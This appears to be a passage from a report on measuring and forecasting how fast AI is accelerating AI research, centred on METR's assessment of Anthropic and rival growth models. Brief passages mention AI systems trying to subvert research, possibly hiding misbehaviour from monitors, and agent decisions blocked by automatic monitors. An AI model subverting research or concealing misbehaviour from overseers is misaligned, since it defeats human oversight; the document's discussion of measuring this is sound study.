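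Surveys are much cheaper. Companies can ask researchers how much faster AI makes them, or how much AI influenced a major decision such as launching a training run. But researchers may overrate a tool because it is new, or underrate it once they take it for granted. They may also forget tasks that AI has taken over completely. When asked about major decisions, they may play down AI's part to protect their reputations.

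Operational metrics come from records of daily work. Software could track how researchers spend their time, and a shift from writing code to instructing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation. But an hour of reviewing may be more tiring than an hour of coding, and the software can't detect that difference. Companies could also record defects in AI-written work, along with the kind of review it received, and count incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research. Fewer incidents could mean that the systems behave better or that they have become better at hiding misbehaviour.

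Chan and colleagues add organisational metrics, taken from staffing, budgets and internal rules. A shrinking research staff could indicate automation, but staff numbers may rise first, because people become more valuable while AI still needs their direction. Other metrics include the share of research spending that goes on compute, how a company divides its compute among activities, and which actions AI may take without human approval.

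The metrics are more useful in combination. For example, it is a serious concern if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work increase. Outsiders rarely see both trends. Chan and colleagues rate the commercial sensitivity of benchmark results and staff surveys as low, but that of records of AI's role in major decisions as high, so companies are most willing to publish the metrics from which outsiders learn least about how they work.

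### Code, productivity and progress

Google's parent company says that AI generates half of the new code at Google. This figure doesn't show how much more the engineers get done, since they may spend the time they save on checking the AI's code, and AI may write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. A share also can't go above 100%, so it stops being informative when automation becomes extensive.

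Individual productivity is a different quantity, and it is hard to define. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that one participant, who worked at a leading AI company, had used AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training models. He could not have made nearly that many himself, but without AI he might not have wanted a thousand, so the hours saved probably overstate the value. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI use.

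Anthropic's report of a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview has the same problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such a gain as one where Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its technical staff instead did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The article calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

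Company-wide progress also depends on things that don't speed up when employees do. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code and six spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 weeks, so it is only about 1.6 times as fast.

The growth model gives a similar answer. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labour has one third of the weight in research effort. If that is right and compute stays fixed, making every researcher four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and making them twelve times as productive raises it 2.3-fold. Researchers could therefore truthfully report a twelvefold gain in their own productivity while their company progresses only about twice as fast.

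### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public attempt to measure company-wide progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

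The central measurement is a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's capabilities index. Its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed how it analysed the data.

METR's overall conclusion is a judgement that also draws on interviews and other internal evidence. Most of the project's staff believe that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to a German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

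The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR had inside access only to Anthropic, so the comparison presumably uses the other companies' public models. In any case, planners shouldn't apply the 1.9 figure to the whole industry.

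METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share would mean that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

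Such other factors appear to have sped up AI progress before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and the apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress even if people invented it without AI.

METR's report includes informal Slack polls in which staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. That is twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

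METR had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing its sample size, its framing of questions and METR's own research on how poorly people estimate gains from AI. But METR still considers surveys useful alongside other evidence, since they are cheap and can address questions that other methods can't.

The polls are compatible with the index. By the calculation above, a twelvefold gain for every researcher would raise research effort 2.3-fold. If staff exaggerated threefold, the effect would be 1.6-fold, which would still explain much of the acceleration. This agreement can't confirm METR's estimate, because the result depends entirely on the weight given to compute.

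METR found no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would stop progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more details. The translation on uncutnews.ch also lists reasons the main estimate could be wrong. The index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is. But the index has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects, and some growth rates may have risen again recently.

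### What readers have to take on trust

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

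According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up other developers. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that saying exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information. He wrote that it might also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The safety argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell which redactions were for safety and which were for business reasons.

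As a result, readers have to rely most on METR's judgement about how much of the acceleration AI caused and what might stop it, which are the points that matter most to a forecast. METR accepts that the public shouldn't have to trust it this much. Even with full access, METR was not certain, and it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Some details of the process affect how much to trust the result. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

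Without an inside check, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's public account, which said in August that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. Describing 1.97 as "less than 2" is accurate, but gives readers a poor idea of how close it is to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*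 (2026) adds that the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The gap between internal and public models

Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that outsiders can't use. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, a public Anthropic model, earlier put the acceleration at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, but the internal models' scores now rule this out.

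Anthropic finished training the first of the three newest models in July 2026 and had not released it when METR published in November, so anyone relying on public models was at least three months behind.

Toner and colleagues expect this gap to widen if research accelerates. The workshop's participants disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that it is possible. In one scenario, research accelerates enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside. METR's findings are less extreme, but they surprised well-informed people. thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

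### The developers' own figures

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index grades research work from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human oversight. The share of Anthropic's AI research at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

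This is a large change in six months, but it is hard to convert into an estimate of how much faster research is going. If many tasks were already close to AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them to that level. The share would also rise if the company started doing more of the work that AI is good at. And if the remaining 74% includes the slowest steps, automating the other 26% may hardly affect the overall pace. Anthropic points out that companies lack standard methods for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

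Some of the company's other figures concern oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the oversight gap is growing without also knowing how many bad decisions the monitors missed.

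Anthropic also estimated that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work during one week in July. METR had planned to check how the company divides compute between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment. The 6% estimate therefore has no outside confirmation.

OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding. This figure measures how heavily the company uses AI, and it would have risen just as much if the extra coding had achieved little. It therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's index, which measures something different, and neither shows how much faster either company is progressing.

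### Time horizons at the limit of the tests

Time horizons should be easier to compare, because METR tests different companies' models on the same tasks. But the estimates were imprecise even before models became too capable for the tasks to measure well. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the method's limitations, a METR researcher (2026) writes that they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

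The required success rate matters even more. At 80%, the same model's horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model set a record at the 50% level, but someone who needs reliable work from it would see almost no progress.

Newer models have made the problem worse, because once they solve nearly all the available tasks, nobody can calculate how fast the horizon is growing. METR would need longer tasks, but an expert has to spend about a month grading a month-long task, and models may improve considerably in the meantime.

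In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that by February 2026 agents had completed some very well-specified programming projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than expected from the agents' measured time horizons. The researcher no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and doubted that METR's staff could build similar new software tasks quickly enough to measure the agents' abilities.

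### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Better measurements might still not tell planners whether an intelligence explosion is coming. At the CSET workshop, participants with strong opinions expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues argue that these views depend on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve the disagreement.

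A rise from 26% to 60% in the share of research that AI leads at Anthropic would fit either an explosion or a plateau. People who expect an explosion would see the automated workforce growing as predicted, while those who expect a plateau would say that AI has taken over the easier tasks and that the hard ones will now limit progress. METR's doubled pace is also ambiguous, because the start of a sustained acceleration could look like a temporary spurt for a year or more.

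Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, though they still want companies to disclose more. METR's assessment supports both points. It persuaded many people that progress is already faster than they had thought, but those who examined the internal evidence remained uncertain how to interpret it as a whole.

Planners learn more from repeated measurements of pace, automation and compute at the same company than from a single impressive figure, because repeated measurements can help show what limits the pace of research. If the remaining human tasks are the main constraint, each further increase in automation should raise the pace by less. If compute for experiments is the constraint, companies should gain little from better automated researchers until they add computers.

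### Indicators for an outside planner

Outsiders can also look for effects beyond the AI companies. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Researchers can use such records without a developer's cooperation, but the number of discoveries can also rise because more people are looking for them.

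Revenue is another public sign, though an ambiguous one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have risen as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company sped up.

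The table leaves out time horizons until METR has tasks that are hard enough for the newest models.

| Indicator | Source | Delay | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of a capabilities index | Epoch AI and developers' technical documents | Months, because companies use new models internally first | Benchmarks saturate, and public data omit the newest models |
| Inside assessment of a company's pace | METR | A week after access ended, but with no regular schedule | Readers can't check redacted evidence |
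| Share of research that AI leads | Anthropic | Weeks, when the company chooses to publish | The company grades its own work, and the share doesn't measure speed |
| Staff estimates of productivity | Developers and METR | Weeks to months | People exaggerate, and individual gains don't carry over to the company |
| Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms | Public records | The time needed to verify and publish a discovery | More effort or better reporting can raise the numbers |
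| Revenue of AI companies | Company statements and news reports | Weeks to months | Fast-growing companies gain weight in the total |

When indicators disagree, the difference can help show what is driving or limiting progress. If AI leads a growing share of the research but the capabilities index keeps rising at the same rate, something else is probably limiting progress, such as compute. If the index accelerates while AI's share of the work stays the same, the more likely cause is a new method or a larger budget. The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is strongest when automation increases first, the index then accelerates, and compute has not grown unusually fast. METR's findings at Anthropic only partly fit this pattern. Training compute didn't drive the acceleration, but the index began to rise faster in October 2025, when factors other than AI probably played a large part.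 In February 2026, AI still led under 1% of the company's research.

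## Making forecasts when the rate of progress may change

Benchmark scores, revenue and the share of research that AI leads show how fast AI is progressing now. A forecaster also has to predict how that speed will change, and the evidence of late 2026 is consistent with several predictions. Extrapolating only from the most likely one hides most of the uncertainty. Using several growth models is safer, as is deciding in advance what evidence would make one of them more credible.

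### A procedure

A forecaster can do this in six steps:

1. Choose a quantity that someone will publish and that people on both sides of the dispute would read in the same way.
2. Write rival models of how it grows, each with a reason behind it.
3. Give each model a weight, meaning the probability that it is roughly right.
4. State the conditions, such as continued growth in compute and no deliberate slowdown.
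5. Fix an expiry date, after which nobody should use the forecast without redoing it.
6. Name the observations that would shift the weights.

A vague prediction can't be tested until someone defines its terms. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Ryan Greenblatt tried to make this prediction testable. He had to supply his own definition of powerful AI, and he gave the prediction about a 6% chance under that definition. He also wished that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions. These are especially useful when the pace of progress may change, because they can be proven wrong early enough for planners to react.

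For the second step, at least four models of the time horizon have serious arguments behind them:

- **Steady growth.** Every doubling takes the same time.
- **Accelerating growth.** Each doubling takes less time than the last, for example because AI speeds up its own development more and more.
- **A surge that fades.** *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put recent doublings at about 3.5 months, compared with seven months before 2024. It attributed the surge largely to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at that rate once it takes a sizeable share of their compute.
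- **A single step up.** In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball's low case is that automated research has an effect like that of reasoning models, after which companies released new models every three or four months instead of every six to nine.

The weights have to rest partly on arguments about mechanisms, because the data aren't yet sufficient to set them. Todd reports a common argument for accelerating growth, that an AI system able to plan and correct its own errors well enough for a task of several weeks should soon manage one of several months. A reader of his article objected that handling multi-week tasks well doesn't make a junior developer ready to direct a large project for years. Neither argument is decisive, so a weight near zero or near 100% on accelerating growth would be hard to defend.

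The faster a quantity changes, the sooner forecasts of it should expire. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and had to issue an update that October. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best systems' time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. When a quantity changes this fast, a forecast more than about six months old is mostly useful as a historical record.

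Todd took the sixth step in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored above the trend on the company's capabilities index. He considered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large training run, a gain in general skills, and faster research. He then listed what to watch over the next three months, including whether the next one or two major models also beat the trend and whether the price of renting compute kept rising. If a large training run caused the jump, later models should fall back towards the old trend. If faster research caused it, they should rise further above it.

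### A worked example

This example uses the 50% time horizon of the best model METR has tested. It starts at 16 hours, roughly METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The first target is a work-month of 167 hours, a figure METR's Megan Kinniment gave to IEEE Spectrum, according to *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主* (張, 2025). The second target is a work-year of 2,000 hours.

Going from 16 to 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, since log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4, and a work-year takes about 7. If every doubling takes four months, the dates follow by multiplication. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first takes 4 months, the second 3.6 and the third 3.24, and n doublings together take:

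t = 40 · (1 − 0.9^n) months

The table adds an immediate return to seven-month doublings as a simple version of the fading surge.

| Growth model | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 12 months | 21 months |
| Doubles every 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

The accelerating formula reaches infinity after 40 months, so nobody should rely on it near that date.

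The table leaves out the uncertainty about the starting value, which METR's interval puts between 8.5 and 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings. If the value doubles every four months, it reaches a work-month in about 17 months from the low end and about 6 from the high end. Uncertainty about the starting value can move the date by almost eleven months, while the choice between steady and accelerating growth moves it by a month and a half.

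New measurements don't distinguish these two models for a long time. The models predict horizons of 45 and 47 hours after six months, and 128 and 167 hours after a year. The gap reaches 2.7 doublings only after two years, when they predict about 1,000 and 6,600 hours.

Suppose a planner gives the two models equal weight, then gets one new measurement that falls exactly on the accelerating curve. Assume that METR's interval is a 95% interval and that the first and second measurements have independent errors of that size. The weight on acceleration should then rise from 50% to only 52% if the new measurement comes after 12 months, to 67% after 18 months and to 98% after 24 months. But the accelerating curve reaches a work-year after 21 months, three months before the measurement that would be convincing.

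This is somewhat too pessimistic. If METR's tasks overstate every model's time horizon by the same factor, the error cancels out of the growth rate and the curves can be told apart sooner. Measuring many models also helps. But a planner who needs an early answer needs measures other than the time horizon, such as how much each new model speeds up research.

An early result comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that refers to a 50% success rate, it fits both of the faster growth models, which put the horizon at about 46 hours six months after the start. Seven-month doublings would have produced about 29 hours. The result is therefore weak evidence against a slowdown, and it doesn't help distinguish steady from accelerating growth. METR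 also changed its set of tasks between the two measurements, so they aren't strictly comparable.

The models can be combined into a probability by giving steady growth a weight of one half and the other two a quarter each. Allowing for the uncertain starting value, the chance of reaching a work-month by the end of June 2027 is about 63%. If seven-month doublings get half the weight and the others a quarter each, the chance is about 45%. These weights are only illustrations, but they show that a possible slowdown matters more than a possible acceleration for a date this near. For the work-year the two matter about equally, because although a slowdown could delay it by 21 months and acceleration could bring it forward by only 7, a planner may find it far worse to be unprepared for the earlier date.

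A complete forecast would also include the assumptions behind the 63%, which are continued growth in compute and no deliberate slowdown. It would expire at the end of March 2027, or earlier if METR changed its tasks again.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, would arrive in the 2050s. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra estimated how much compute AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then calculated how long growth in compute and better algorithms would take to meet that requirement.

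Most of her premises held up better than her critics', but her date now looks about twenty years too late. Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement in 2023, which brought the median forward only from 2053 to 2043. If her estimate of the distance was about right, the error most likely came from the assumed rate of growth.

A more recent forecast shows how much the predicted date depends on the doubling time. According to 張, METR's seven-month doubling time implied in July 2025 that AI would manage month-long tasks by early 2030. With four-month doublings from the 16-hour starting value, the same target and method give a date of spring 2027, almost three years earlier.

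The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateur forecasters, found that its experts had underestimated progress on benchmarks. By contrast, AI 2027, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027, predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred, according to a grading published in February 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. The expected date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting platform Metaculus also moved later. Both kinds of error may have occurred at once because benchmarks can improve quickly while a single lagging ability delays a broader milestone.

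The AI Futures Project's revisions show how unstable forecasts of full coding automation are. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put full automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to help less before that point.

In April 2026 the group instead moved its forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes an "automated coder" as AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a shorter doubling time. He was also so impressed by a new model that he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by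 about six months.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. By August they had come to prefer extrapolating uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes engineers. They track how long uplift minus one takes to double, so an increase in uplift from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling. Uplift is closer to what they want to forecast, but estimates of it depend heavily on engineers' self-reports.

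Then METR published its November assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the AI 2027 scenario had placed five months later. The group had become more cautious about this same input in December. Within eleven months, its members had moved a major date by more than a year three times. Revising a forecast is good practice, but a planner who adopts their latest date should expect it to move by a similar amount again.

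### The fast and slow views in late 2026

After METR's report, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project came to expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) in 2027. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work.

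Others revised their forecasts too. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong. Greenblatt said the findings made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi changed his forecast less, because he thought the companies' own statements had already justified most of the revision.

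| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Buck Shlegeris, according to Rodriguez | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |

These forecasts can't simply be averaged because they are for different milestones. An SAR might transform AI research while remaining poor at other work, and superintelligence is more demanding than the other two milestones.

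They also rely on a disputed measurement. Rodriguez describes the philosopher Toby Ord's alternative reading of the index scores, which is that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually produce a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part Anthropic did not redact. Outsiders can't check the rest. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to undermine it, but ended up convinced by it.

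Some evidence supports the slow view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own researchers gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

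A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling it delays the fast view's forecast by only about 20 months. The slow view therefore depends mainly on growth also being slower, and Naam argues that it is. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or AI 2027 implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they complete at those fairly low success rates at least doubled in seven months, which fits both a seven-month doubling time and a shorter one. Estimated success also varies greatly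 by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The two sides disagree most about judgement. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), examined public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and open-ended tasks. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal gives METR's latest doubling time for the time horizon as 3.6 months, so METR found both rapid progress on checkable tasks and poor results on judgement in the same update.

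If choosing research directions requires the kind of judgement these tasks test, automation could be slow even as the time horizon lengthens. A planner could therefore repeat the judgement tests with each generation of models. The fast view deserves more weight if METR's staff begin to use AI-designed evaluations, and the slow view deserves more if they still find none useful after the time horizon has passed a work-month.

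Neither side's dates cover the whole range of opinion. Astral Codex Ten describes the wider discussion about AGI as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect the current approach to fail. Given this disagreement, planning around a single date is less useful than following thezvi's advice to allow for critical events in 2027 without depending on them.

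### METR's pilot study on acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small survey to find out what evidence would change forecasters' minds about acceleration. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training budgets with better methods. If a new model uses twice the compute and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that improvements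 made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up, and that growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate.

METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI had passed certain tests. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the median forecasts became 20.5% and 18%. The groups now almost agreed, though nearly all the change came from the superforecasters. Beating people at the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark would have changed the forecasts little, because many forecasters already expected it by 2027.

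The groups disagreed much more about consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, while the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts mostly took such acceleration to mean AGI, which they expected to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention. Better measurements of AI research may therefore do little to settle what acceleration would do to society.

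METR calls the results only suggestive. With eight experts, one person can shift a median considerably, and on several questions their answers differed by orders of magnitude. Some also seem to have understood the definitions differently. METR's November assessment doesn't answer the main question either, because it covers one company, uses a later baseline and measures index scores instead of effective compute.

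### Experts who share their evidence

Several people revised their forecasts in the same direction within days of METR's report, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they were all responding to the same heavily redacted document. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that these forecasters belong to a small community. Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, another prominent forecaster of near-term danger. Greenblatt's article on Anthropic's prediction thanks Cotra, Shlegeris, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Kinniment for comments or discussion.

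People who know each other can all be right, but they add less information than their number suggests. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Six forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation among AI forecasters, but a planner can reduce it by collecting estimates before participants see each other's and by asking people who rely on different evidence. The same steps would help with the sceptics, since several of them could be relying on the same figures from OpenAI.

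### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

The AI Futures Project forecasts an SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and uses the forecast to argue that companies should pause or slow down. If companies do so, the forecast's condition is no longer met, and an SAR may not arrive in 2027. Critics could then call the forecast wrong even though it had helped persuade companies to slow down. A forecast can also speed up development if it leads investors or rival companies to conclude that they must move faster.

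A planner can handle this by forecasting the response separately. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 30%, and the chance of an SAR in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. The overall chance of an SAR is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Someone preparing for whatever happens needs the 45%, but someone deciding whether to slow down needs the 60% and the 10%. Publishing only the 45% would make the risk of not slowing down look smaller than it is to the people who could still reduce it.

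If a slowdown happens, nobody can score the 60% forecast directly. Intermediate predictions about the months before the slowdown can still show whether the forecaster's model was good.

### Questions that expire before they resolve

Some forecasts fail because the question stops being useful. Second Thoughts observed in 2025 that nobody could forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2027, because tests hard enough for those systems did not yet exist. The participants in METR's pilot expected this to happen to RE-Bench. It could also happen to the worked example if METR's longest tasks become too easy.

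The question should therefore include a fallback. The pilot's definition of effective compute relied on a hypothetical panel of experts, who would compare the economic value of different models using whatever tests were available. Such a panel is slower and more subjective than a benchmark, but it can't run out of hard questions. Forecasters can also ask about several levels, such as 50, 167 and 500 hours, so that at least one remains informative if progress is much faster or slower than expected.

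### What AI forecasters add

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark, and the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. The best systems are specialised ones from start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. General models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

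The main benefit of AI forecasting for a planner is its lower cost. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars, so organisations rarely repeat the exercise. With AI, a planner can redo a forecast whenever it goes out of date, ask the same question under twenty different conditions, and check whether the answers are consistent.

But the most important questions here are largely conditional, and AI's skill at answering them is much less certain. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually. The institute is preparing a new test.

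Even a good conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose a planner asks how likely a disaster is if companies slow down. Companies are more likely to slow down after alarming incidents, so the probability may be higher than if they don't slow down, even if slowing down doesn't cause disasters. The planner wants to know how a slowdown would change the risk, and nobody can check that directly because only one of the two futures happens.

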